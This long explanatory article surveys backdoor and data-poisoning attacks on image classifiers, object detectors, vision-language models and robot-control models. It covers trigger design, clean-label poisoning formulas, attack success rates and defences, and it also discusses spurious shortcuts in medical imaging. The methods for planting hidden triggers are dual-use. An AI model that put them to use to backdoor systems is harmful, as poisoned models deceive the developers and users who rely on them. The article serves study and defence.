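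Even with a network trained on clean data for comparison, the smaller drops in accuracy would be hard to interpret. If the test had included 400 speed-limit signs, chance could have moved each network's accuracy on them by 3 or 4 points either way. Randomness in training, such as in the starting weights, also affects accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that repeated runs of the same training often differ substantially in test accuracy. *Overcoming Labelled Data Scarcity for Defect Classification in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2025) puts the typical variation at a few percentage points for large-scale training, but one of its own models, trained on little data, had a standard deviation of up to 11%.

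The 12-point fall is probably too large to be chance, and it would justify rejecting the network. A user who required at least 85% accuracy in every class would have rejected all three backdoored networks and accepted the clean one. But the user would have needed to know that 85% was achievable, and a trainer who expected such a rule could have kept adjusting the network until it passed.

An inspector could also reject the network without finding its backdoor. The low accuracy was on clean speed-limit signs, while the dangerous fault was in stop signs, where clean accuracy changed by less than 2 points. A full confusion matrix would have shown whether the network was mistaking speed-limit signs for stop signs, which might have made the inspector suspicious of that pair of classes. But it would not have shown that a yellow square on a stop sign triggers the backdoor.

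### Neurons that respond to the trigger

Gu and colleagues also looked inside their networks. These image networks begin with convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors called filters across the picture. Early layers usually respond to simple features such as edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer had become dedicated to detecting the trigger.

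The researchers found no such filters in the road-sign networks. They suspect this was partly because the signs and their triggers appeared at many sizes and angles, so no single small pattern would match them all. The trigger did affect the last convolutional layer. The researchers averaged each neuron's output there over clean pictures and over triggered pictures, then calculated the difference. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger had no effect on the other neurons.

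This comparison requires pictures that contain the trigger, and an inspector who doesn't know the trigger cannot make them. The researchers suggested looking instead for parts of the network that stay inactive during validation. Later methods search for the trigger itself.

### From American signs to Swedish ones

Many developers save money through transfer learning, which means adapting an existing network to a new task. They often keep the convolutional layers, assuming that detecting edges and shapes is useful for any picture, and retrain only the last few layers on their own data. Since the trigger-detecting neurons are in a convolutional layer, they should remain after the retraining.

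To test this, Gu and colleagues acted as a developer who downloads a backdoored US network and adapts it to Swedish road signs. They retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures and increased the number of classes from three to five. They did the same with a US network that had no backdoor. The table gives the average accuracy of the retrained networks, in per cent.

| Swedish network adapted from | Clean signs | Signs with the trigger |
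|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Backdoored US network, trigger neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3 | 45.1 |

The network with the backdoor was 2.2 points more accurate on clean signs than the one without it, so a developer choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked it. On triggered signs it was 8.6 points less accurate. This attack was much weaker than the original because the new last layers had never been trained to give a particular answer when the trigger neurons became active, so the trigger only disrupted the network's answers.

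The attacker can strengthen the effect before publishing the US network by multiplying the weights that feed into the trigger neurons. With a factor of 20, accuracy on images with the trigger fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below that of the network without the backdoor (the figure in the paper's abstract). Accuracy on clean images was also 4.4 points lower (the paper reports 3%), so the stronger backdoor was easier to notice.

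Individual rows of the Swedish results can also mislead. On clean "mandatory" signs, the network with the backdoor scored 69.0% and the one without it scored 55.3%. This 13.7-point gap in the backdoored network's favour is larger than the 12-point fall caused by the bomb.

Someone who wanted to distribute a backdoored network in 2017 would have faced few obstacles. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of ready-made image networks. Each listing was supposed to include a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. They found 22 listings without one. Another popular network had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on the listing mentioned this. The researchers thought the owner had probably forgotten to update the hash.

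Later attacks survive retraining better. NIST describes "latent" backdoors, designed to persist when a developer retrains the last few layers on clean data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on pretrained encoders, networks that turn pictures into general-purpose features. In these attacks, the classifiers that developers build from a backdoored encoder inherit its backdoor.

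### Real objects as triggers

The Post-it photograph did not show how well a backdoor works when a camera records real objects from different distances and angles and in different light. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) examined this for face recognition, using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with seven objects as triggers. The attacks could be highly successful, but only if the triggers were placed carefully, because the networks relied heavily on certain parts of the face.

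Road signs are harder to attack because the camera is moving. In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) filmed signs and vehicles from cars and drones. They found that digitally pasting triggers into training pictures, as Gu and colleagues had done, did not work well against detectors in these videos. They then developed a poisoning method for detectors that did work. In their demonstrations, detectors classified real stop, give-way and keep-left signs with a trigger attached as 110 km/h signs.

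An attack's success rate can overstate its effect. A detector can draw two boxes around the same sign and label one "stop" and the other "speed limit", and the usual attack success rate counts this as a success. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measured how often the detector still reported the true sign. It tested four types of detector on pictures of physical signs that carried a real blue square, from a collection published by Doan and colleagues. The table compares ordinary data poisoning with an attack that also changes the training procedure by adding a penalty whenever the detector confidently reports the true label of a triggered object. The figures are percentages of triggered signs.

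| Detector | Poisoned data only: false sign reported | Poisoned data only: true sign still reported | With penalty: false sign reported | With penalty: true sign still reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 26.8 |
| FCOS | 79.8 | 81.2 | 85.2 | 44.4 |
| DINO | 79.8 | 22.2 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1 | 21.8 | 67.7 | 30.9 |

With poisoned data alone, the Faster R-CNN, the type of detector used in the original stop-sign experiment, reported the false sign 94% of the time, but it also reported the true one 99% of the time. A car that received both reports might still stop, depending on how its software resolved the conflict. Poisoning every eligible training example did not stop this detector from reporting both signs. The penalty removed most of these double reports, but only an attacker who controls the training process can add it.

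These results also partly disagree with those of Doan and colleagues. Digitally pasted triggers carried over to real signs here, and they outperformed Doan and colleagues' method when measured by the usual success rate. How well digital triggers transfer to real ones probably depends a good deal on the training set-up, so a success rate from one experiment is a poor guide to another.

Dunnett and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoors by training the detectors further on 50 or 100 clean pictures. The sign-changing attack remained a significant threat in nearly every case.

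Some newer triggers are harder to see than a sticker. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used fluorescent ink that shows up only under an ultraviolet lamp, so the attacker can switch the trigger on and off from a distance. They tested it on two detectors and on two vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. On 104 photographs of real signs, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time with every model. The detectors' average score on clean pictures fell by only 0.14 points. The conditions were favourable, with steady lighting and both the camera and the lamp five metres from the sign. The success rate dropped sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres away.

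Ordinary clothes can also serve as triggers. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) describes a dataset of about 11,800 images and video frames for studying detectors that fail to detect a person near a particular T-shirt or hat. In *Phantom*, the trigger is an interaction between objects in the scene.

Researchers have begun to test backdoors on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and written instructions into movements. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports trials on a real robot arm in which the trigger was meant to make the arm carry out a sequence of actions chosen by the attacker, such as putting a piece of fried chicken in the rubbish bin. This worked 50% of the time on average, less often than in simulation. The arm completed its ordinary tasks only 60% of the time, so some of the attack's failures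 may be due to the robot's general unreliability rather than the backdoor.

Visible triggers are unreliable in such settings because lighting and surroundings vary. *State Backdoor* (2026) instead uses the starting position of the robot's arm as the trigger. Across five models and five real-world tasks, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time without affecting normal performance.

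## Poisoned images that pass human inspection

The stop signs in the BadNets experiment were labeled "speed limit", so anyone who looked through the training pictures could have found them. A customer who outsources training can't inspect those pictures, but a developer who collects pictures from other people can have someone check the labels. Attackers can respond by hiding the trigger or by using only correctly labeled pictures.

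### Faint patterns and ordinary glasses

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studies an attacker who can only add examples to someone else's training data. The main case is a face-recognition system that lets employees into a building. An insider slips pictures into the training data under the name of an employee with wide access. The insider doesn't know the network's design and hasn't seen the rest of the data. Later, anyone who presents the trigger to the camera gets in as that employee.

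One trigger was a pattern mixed faintly into the whole picture. For a face x and a pattern k, the poisoned picture is

α × k + (1 − α) × x

where α sets how visible the pattern is. At α = 0.2, a cartoon cat still showed up like a watermark, but a pattern of random noise was hard to notice. The attacker can keep α small in the training data, where a checker might look, and use a larger value when triggering the backdoor.

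The researchers used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. A network trained on clean data recognised 97.83% of the test pictures. They then added 115 pictures containing the noise pattern at strength α = 0.2 to the training data, and counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the false name a probability above 0.85. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the test pictures had the pattern at the same strength, and 97% of the time at α = 0.5. The poisoned network still recognised 97.82% of the clean test pictures.

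A person can't blend noise into their own face, so the researchers also tried glasses. They digitally added a certain pair to people's faces in 57 training pictures. The attack then succeeded around 90% of the time, and clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98%. Other glasses did not set off the backdoor. When the researchers made the glasses nearly transparent in the training pictures, 57 examples were still enough for large purple sunglasses, but the attack worked only 7% of the time with large black-framed reading glasses.

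Real glasses were less reliable. Five volunteers posed in them at five angles, and the researchers had to include real photographs in the poison as well as edited ones. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned pictures, the attack worked on every photograph of two volunteers. For the other three, it still failed on some photographs even with 200 poisoned pictures.

The 115 poisoned pictures make up only 0.02% of the data, so a checker sampling at random would have to look at about 5,000 to expect to find one. But the average person in the collection had about 470 pictures, so roughly a fifth of those under the chosen name would show somebody else. A checker who went through the data name by name could notice that without seeing the trigger.

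### Feature collision

Poisoned images are harder to spot when their labels are correct. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used correctly labelled pictures to make a network misclassify one target picture, which the attacker never alters. The attack has no trigger, so it is closer to the focused attack on SpamBayes than to a backdoor. Some researchers use "backdoor" more broadly. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Yasur, Lederer and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 methods, divides clean-label backdoors into those with a trigger and those without.

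The attack exploits the difference between how a picture looks and how a network represents it. All the layers except the last turn a picture x into a list of numbers f(x), its features, and the last layer classifies the picture from those numbers. Suppose the attacker wants the network to call a certain fish a dog. The attacker starts with an ordinary picture of a dog, b, and looks for the picture p that minimises

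‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β × ‖p − b‖²

where t is the target fish. The first term is small when the network represents p like the fish, and the second is small when p looks like the original dog. β sets the balance between them. A person who sees p labels it "dog", correctly.

In the simplest case, the developer keeps the earlier layers fixed and trains only the last one. That layer computes a score, w · f(x) + c, and answers "dog" if the score is above zero. Training adjusts w and c. The scores of the poisoned dog and the target fish can differ by only so much:

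|score(p) − score(t)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖f(p) − f(t)‖

If training raises the poisoned dog's score above the right-hand side, the fish's score must also be above zero. Nothing in the training data lowers the fish's score again, because the fish is the target and is not in that data.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this with 900 training pictures of dogs, 900 of fish, and a single poisoned picture. They repeated the experiment 1,099 times, with a different test picture as the target each time, and the attack always worked. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about two test pictures, one of which was the target. A check like RONI, which measures how new examples affect accuracy, would therefore miss the attack. The attack worked every time partly because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples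 to fit, so it could fit every one, including the poison.

An attack using a single poisoned picture failed when the developer retrained every layer. The researchers tried to make a small network classify an aeroplane as a frog. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten classes. Retraining changed the early layers until the network represented the poisoned frog like other frogs, while still representing the aeroplane like other aeroplanes.

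To prevent this separation, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poisoned pictures made from different originals and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. This made a network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The attack succeeded on 70% of aeroplanes that were already hard for the network to classify, and on 53% of typical ones. The researchers thought that a labeller would almost certainly still label the poisoned frogs as frogs, but they did not test this on people.

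### Making the trigger easier to learn than the picture

Feature collision affects one chosen picture. An attacker who wants a trigger that works on any picture could try adding it to correctly labelled pictures of the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that this usually fails. Even when they put a small corner pattern on a quarter of the pictures in the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

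A simplified calculation shows why. Let e be the evidence for the correct label in the picture's content, and r the weight that the network gives to the trigger. The network's probability for the label is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e + r)))

and the loss is −ln p. The slope of this loss with respect to r is −(1 − p), so each training step raises r in proportion to 1 − p. If the picture is clearly a bird, with e = 4.6, then p is already 0.99 before the network has learned anything about the trigger. The push on r is only 0.01.

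Turner and colleagues therefore altered the pictures before adding the trigger, so that the content would mislead the network while a person still saw the correct class. If e is −2.2, p starts at 0.10 and the push on r is 0.90, which is 90 times as strong. r must rise to 6.8 to reach a probability of 0.99 on this picture. A weight that large can also override the content of other pictures. A clear picture of a truck might have e = −4 for "bird", which gives a probability of 0.02 without the trigger and 0.94 with it.

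They made the alterations in two ways. One used an image generator to move the picture slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, turned the picture into an adversarial example against a separately trained network with loss L:

x′ = the picture within distance ε of x that maximises L(x′, y)

The label y stays correct, and the limit ε keeps the change small enough for a person to accept.

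The attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the classes with 75 altered pictures, which were 1.5% of one class and 0.15% of the training set. Accuracy on clean pictures did not noticeably change. A less visible trigger needed about 300 altered pictures. Wherever this fainter trigger worked more than 20% of the time, showing it at full strength raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

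The researchers also tracked the loss on the poisoned pictures during training. It was low with the trigger present and stayed high when they removed it, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify those pictures. Using heavy random noise instead of adversarial changes made the attack weaker. Noise hides the content, so the network may learn to use the trigger only when the picture contains little other evidence. An adversarial change adds evidence for a wrong class, which the trigger has to outweigh.

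Some triggers work on correctly labelled pictures without any such alteration. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, added a faint brightness gradient to handwritten digits, which normally have a plain dark background. When they added it to 20% of the pictures of the target digit, the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 77% depending on the digit. At 40% it ranged from 69% to 91%, and clean accuracy stayed above 97%.

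Traffic signs were harder to attack because their backgrounds vary more. Adding a faint wave pattern to 20% of one class's training images gave success rates between 26% and 73%, and using a stronger version of the pattern at test time raised these to between 78% and 93%. These figures are averages over only the seven sign classes that were easiest to fool, so the rates across all classes were lower.

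### What clean-label attacks still cost

The early clean-label attacks needed either many poisoned pictures or a good knowledge of the victim's network. Barni and colleagues did not need that knowledge, but estimated that they had to corrupt about ten times as many pictures as an attacker who can change labels. Shafahi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the network and its weights, which is realistic if the developer starts from a popular public network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable under that assumption. But a poisoned picture of a dog that resembles the target fish in one network may not resemble it in another, because networks can represent the same pictures differently. Turner and colleagues' attack still worked, but less well, when they prepared the poison using a different type of network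 and a different collection of pictures.

Abbasi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that clean-label attacks still typically require more elaborate optimisation, more knowledge of the network, or substitute data. Attackers have found ways to use less poison. *Wicked Oddities* attributes the high poisoning rates of early attacks partly to the random choice of pictures, since some pictures contribute much more to the attack than others.

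By 2026 at least one attack needed no knowledge of the network and, on small pictures, little poison. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed faint pattern designed without training a network or looking at any data. The table compares it with three earlier attacks, including COMBAT, which trains a separate network to generate its triggers. All four attacks were limited to equally faint changes and the same number of poisoned pictures. CIFAR-100 has the same number of pictures as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and the last column uses 100 classes of larger photographs from the ImageNet collection. The first four rows give attack success rates in per cent.

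| | CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned pictures | CIFAR-100, 50 poisoned pictures | ImageNet subset, 520 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Barni and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| COMBAT | 6.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | 95.7 | 96.4 | 83.8 |
| Poisoned share of the target class | 0.4% | 10% | 40% |

The older attacks did badly partly because they were tested with less poison than their designers had used. Turner and colleagues' attack, for example, originally needed at least 75 poisoned pictures. With one poisoned picture in CIFAR-10, networks gave the attacker's answer on 74% of pictures with the new pattern, compared with about 5% for networks trained on clean data.

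The number of poisoned pictures needed is still a serious limitation for larger photographs. The 520 pictures were only 0.4% of the ImageNet subset but 40% of the target class, and the success rate fell to 59% with 460. The success rate also depends on the type of network. Against two transformers, a newer design than the convolutional networks in most of these experiments, it was only 36% and 50% on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned pictures, and 54% and 76% with 100. The attacker still needs to alter pictures of the target class that the developer will train on.

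Another drawback of hard-to-see triggers, Abbasi and colleagues note, is that they often fail after strong physical distortion or heavy image processing. An attacker can avoid this by hiding the trigger only during training. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) made tiny changes to correctly labelled pictures to plant backdoors that physical objects activate. Their method outperformed attacks that used false labels in some difficult physical tests.

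### What label checks catch

People can find mislabelled poisoned images if they have a way to choose which images to inspect. Turner and colleagues put 100 mislabelled pictures containing a trigger into a training set of 50,000. They then trained a network on 1,024 clean pictures and used it to calculate the loss on every picture in the poisoned set. The 300 pictures with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. The rest of the poisoned pictures would still be in the data, but a checker who saw 20 pictures with the same odd pattern and the wrong label would have good reason to suspect an attack.

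Cruder automatic checks did not detect the pictures that Chen and colleagues had poisoned. Counting the pictures under each name did not expose the poison because the counts already varied widely. Discarding the 5% of pictures that differed most from the average picture removed none of the poison in the two attacks they tested.

People often miss poisoned images when the labels are correct. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisoned images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of those with altered content and correct labels, which was close to chance.

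Software can look for a mismatch between a picture's label and its features that people can't see. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes a defence that compares each picture's label with the labels of the pictures whose features are most similar. If a picture of a frog has been altered so that its features resemble an aeroplane's, its neighbours will be mostly aeroplanes, and its correct label "frog" will look out of place. Han and colleagues consider this defence a strong baseline against clean-label poison.

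The result of a neighbour check depends on which network supplies the features. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested one against FLIP, an attack that changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and leaves every picture untouched. The trigger never appears in the training data, yet the trained network gave the attacker's answer on 99.7% of triggered pictures from the chosen class. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by about three percentage points. Someone who reviewed 100 random pictures would find about three wrong labels, but might take them for ordinary mistakes.

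Dey and Islam measured how well the check ranked wrongly labelled pictures above correctly labelled ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In an attack that made the network classify dogs as cats, the check scored 0.546 with features from the poisoned network, which had learned to fit the false labels. It scored 0.967 with features from a public network that had not been trained on those labels.

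Dey and Islam retrained the network after each defence had deleted the pictures it flagged. Better detection of false labels did not guarantee a safer model. In the dog-to-cat attack, one method ranked the false labels better than another but left an attack success rate 2.6 times as high. Dey and Islam's own label check, which compares each picture with the average features of every class, removed the backdoor when the attacker wanted trucks classified as deer, but about a quarter of the attack survived for three pairs of more similar classes, such as dogs and cats.

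Other defences compare the training data with a small set of pictures that someone has verified as clean. Han and colleagues report that five such defences broke down when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. For one detector, a single poisoned picture among 100 made the results worse than guessing.

A method called SAGE uses a few verified clean and poisoned pictures to flag training pictures that resemble the poisoned ones. Against three triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned pictures while discarding less than 2% of the data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. But a developer can use SAGE this way only after finding some of the poisoned pictures.

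## Spurious features that no attacker planted

A model can learn to rely on misleading details even when nobody has tampered with its training data. Some of the best-documented examples come from medical imaging, where an image may reflect the hospital's practices as well as the patient's condition.

### Surgical ink around moles

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with a violet surgical pen. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested how this ink affected a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The classifier was trained on more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin growths, labeled with their diagnoses.

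The researchers photographed 130 moles (23 melanomas and 107 benign), first without ink and then with it. They also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. The counts in the table follow from the rates they published.

| Photographs | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 86.2% |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 55.4% |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 97.7% |

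The ink more than tripled the false positives. Heat maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer, also highlighted the ink.

The damage looked small when measured by the AUC (area under the curve), a common summary measure, which fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 with ink. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing would give 0.5. Most melanomas still scored higher than most benign moles, but many benign moles now scored above the threshold for a warning.

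Winkler and colleagues suspect that the classifier learned to treat ink as a sign of melanoma because ink was more common on the melanomas in the training pictures. Their experiment tested only the finished classifier, so it can't confirm this. If they are right, a held-out test set from the same clinics would have contained the same pattern, and relying on ink would have improved the classifier's score on it.

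Cropping left 3 false positives, fewer than the 17 without any ink. Something around the moles besides the ink may have misled the classifier too, although cropping also makes the mole fill more of the picture.

A 2021 study by Winkler and co-workers examined the rulers that doctors place beside a mole to show its size, and found no significant difference between the effects of real rulers and digitally pasted ones. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), which describes a way to train classifiers to ignore such objects, therefore made its own test set by pasting rulers onto the unmarked photographs from the ink experiment.

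### X-rays that reveal their hospital

Pneumonia detectors can learn to recognise the hospital that took an X-ray. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both, and used the Indiana X-rays only for testing. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and the test data. The table gives the AUC of each network.

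| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the network trained on both did about as well as a network trained on that hospital alone, even though its score of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals looks like a large improvement.

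Most of the extra performance probably came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the images, would give an AUC of 0.861. Across both collections, 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from NIH. The AUC of such a two-level ranking is the average of these two shares, about 0.86.

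The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

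One network also correctly identified whether each of the 6,254 portable X-rays in a Mount Sinai test set came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers learned only later, by looking through the images by hand, that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with the colours inverted.

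In another experiment, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
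| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the original hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its score at the original hospitals rose and a gap opened between that score and the one in Indiana. It is less certain that its score in Indiana fell, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, so the added data may also have helped.

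Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate also has to be interpreted with some caution. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines used on patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled the X-rays also counted a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia as a positive case. Part of the difference between the hospitals therefore came from labelling, which a network can exploit just as easily as a difference in illness.

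Testing at other hospitals won't expose every shortcut. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that learned to detect the tube could do well at any hospital that uses this treatment but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

### Later work on hospital shortcuts

Collecting data from more hospitals can make the problem worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on four public chest X-ray collections and nine labels, such as pneumonia and enlarged heart. They divided each test set into four groups by hospital and by whether the patient had the condition, then recorded the network's accuracy in its worst group.

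Adding a second hospital's data lowered this figure in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from the added hospital. In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose hospital suggested the right answer and fell for those whose hospital suggested the wrong one, as expected if the network used the hospital as a clue. When the researchers kept the amount of training data constant, adding a hospital did harm in 51% of comparisons.

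The effect depended on the disease. Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped networks detect an enlarged heart but often hurt them on pneumonia, perhaps because pneumonia is harder to see, so the networks rely more on which hospital an X-ray came from. Compton and colleagues also tried discarding X-rays until the disease was equally common in the data from both hospitals. This often helped, but in some cases performance on the worst group was even lower than with data from one hospital.

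*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) describes a different remedy. The researchers first trained a whole network on a task whose data lacked the shortcut, such as detecting pneumonia. They then retrained only the last layer on the task whose data contained it, such as detecting heart failure. The earlier layers were therefore never trained to detect the shortcut, and this simple method reduced the network's reliance on it surprisingly well. Similarly, the road-sign backdoor partly survived retraining because the network's early layers had already learned the trigger.

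### A trigger as one more feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that the distinction between a planted trigger and a natural feature is largely artificial. Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers among normal data. Statisticians can prove that such methods work if they know the shape of the normal data, for example that it follows a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Without one, the researchers argue, a trigger cannot be distinguished from the other features in a dataset.

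They support this with three examples. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained network more likely to answer "cat". This was a deliberate attack, but a cat in a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label. Anyone designing a detector to flag it would have to justify not flagging every other unusual cat.

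Pasting a small tennis ball onto another picture can make a network trained on ordinary ImageNet label it "tennis ball", even though nobody tampered with the training data. Similarly, Liu and co-workers found that adding deer antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures from other classes made networks more likely to classify them as deer.

These examples aren't equally persuasive. A picture with a tennis ball pasted on it does contain a tennis ball, so the network's answer is partly right. Antlers are a real characteristic of deer, and relying on them is a mistake only when they appear somewhere odd. The hat supports the argument best because it has no bearing on whether an animal is a cat. Together the examples make it plausible that the problem has no general solution, but they aren't a mathematical proof.

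If the argument is right, every defence against backdoors needs an assumption about the data or the attack, and an attacker can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four assumptions behind existing defences:

- Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal features. An attacker who knows about the defence can design poison that blends in.
- The trigger is small or has some other known form. A hat is neither small nor a fixed pattern.
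- Poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones. Correctly labelled poison can break this assumption.
- The features needed for good accuracy each occur in more examples than the attacker can corrupt. Real datasets contain many useful features that are rare.

### Measuring the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears" or "contains a red square". They measure a network's output on an example by the margin, which is the score the network gives the example's label minus the highest score it gives any other label. A high margin on a mislabelled poisoned picture means that the network confidently gives the false label.

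Let g(k) be the average margin on examples with a certain feature, when the network has trained on exactly k other examples with that feature. The strength of the feature at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature's strength is the gain in the model's output from one more training example that has the feature. A picture of a rare dog breed has a strong feature, because adding it to the training data quickly improves accuracy on that breed. One more picture with grass in it changes very little.

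To measure a trigger's strength, the researchers put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and gave all of these the same label. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the pictures. The number of poisoned pictures in each half varied, usually between about 230 and 270. For each picture, they took the networks that had not trained on it, grouped them by how many poisoned pictures they had trained on, and averaged the margins in each group.

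The margin on poisoned pictures rose steadily with the number of poisoned pictures in training. The margin on clean pictures stayed flat.

### Searching for the strongest feature

A defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the researchers needed a way to examine all of them at once. They used the 100,000 networks to estimate how much each training picture affects the margin on every other picture. The estimate treats these effects as additive:

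margin on picture z ≈ sum of w(z, i) over the pictures i in the training half

A large w(z, i) means training on picture i makes the network more confident about the label of picture z. Poisoned pictures have this effect on one another because each one strengthens the association between the red square and the false label. The detector therefore looks for a group of pictures with unusually large effects on each other. Khaddaj and colleagues proved that the best-scoring group of the right size is exactly the set of poisoned pictures if the trigger is the strongest feature by a large enough margin and the additive estimate is accurate enough.

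Finding that group exactly would take too long, and the defender doesn't know its size. The researchers tried ten sizes, from 10 to 5,120 pictures. For each size, they started from 1,000 random groups and swapped pictures in and out until the total stopped improving. They gave high scores to pictures that ended up in many of the final groups. They then deleted the highest-scoring tenth of the data, or a fifth in one case, and trained a new network on the rest.

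They tested this against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, half of which used correct labels, at poisoning rates of 1.5% to 10%. The attacks succeeded 16% to 99% of the time without a defence, and at most 3.6% of the time with this one. Deleting so much data lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

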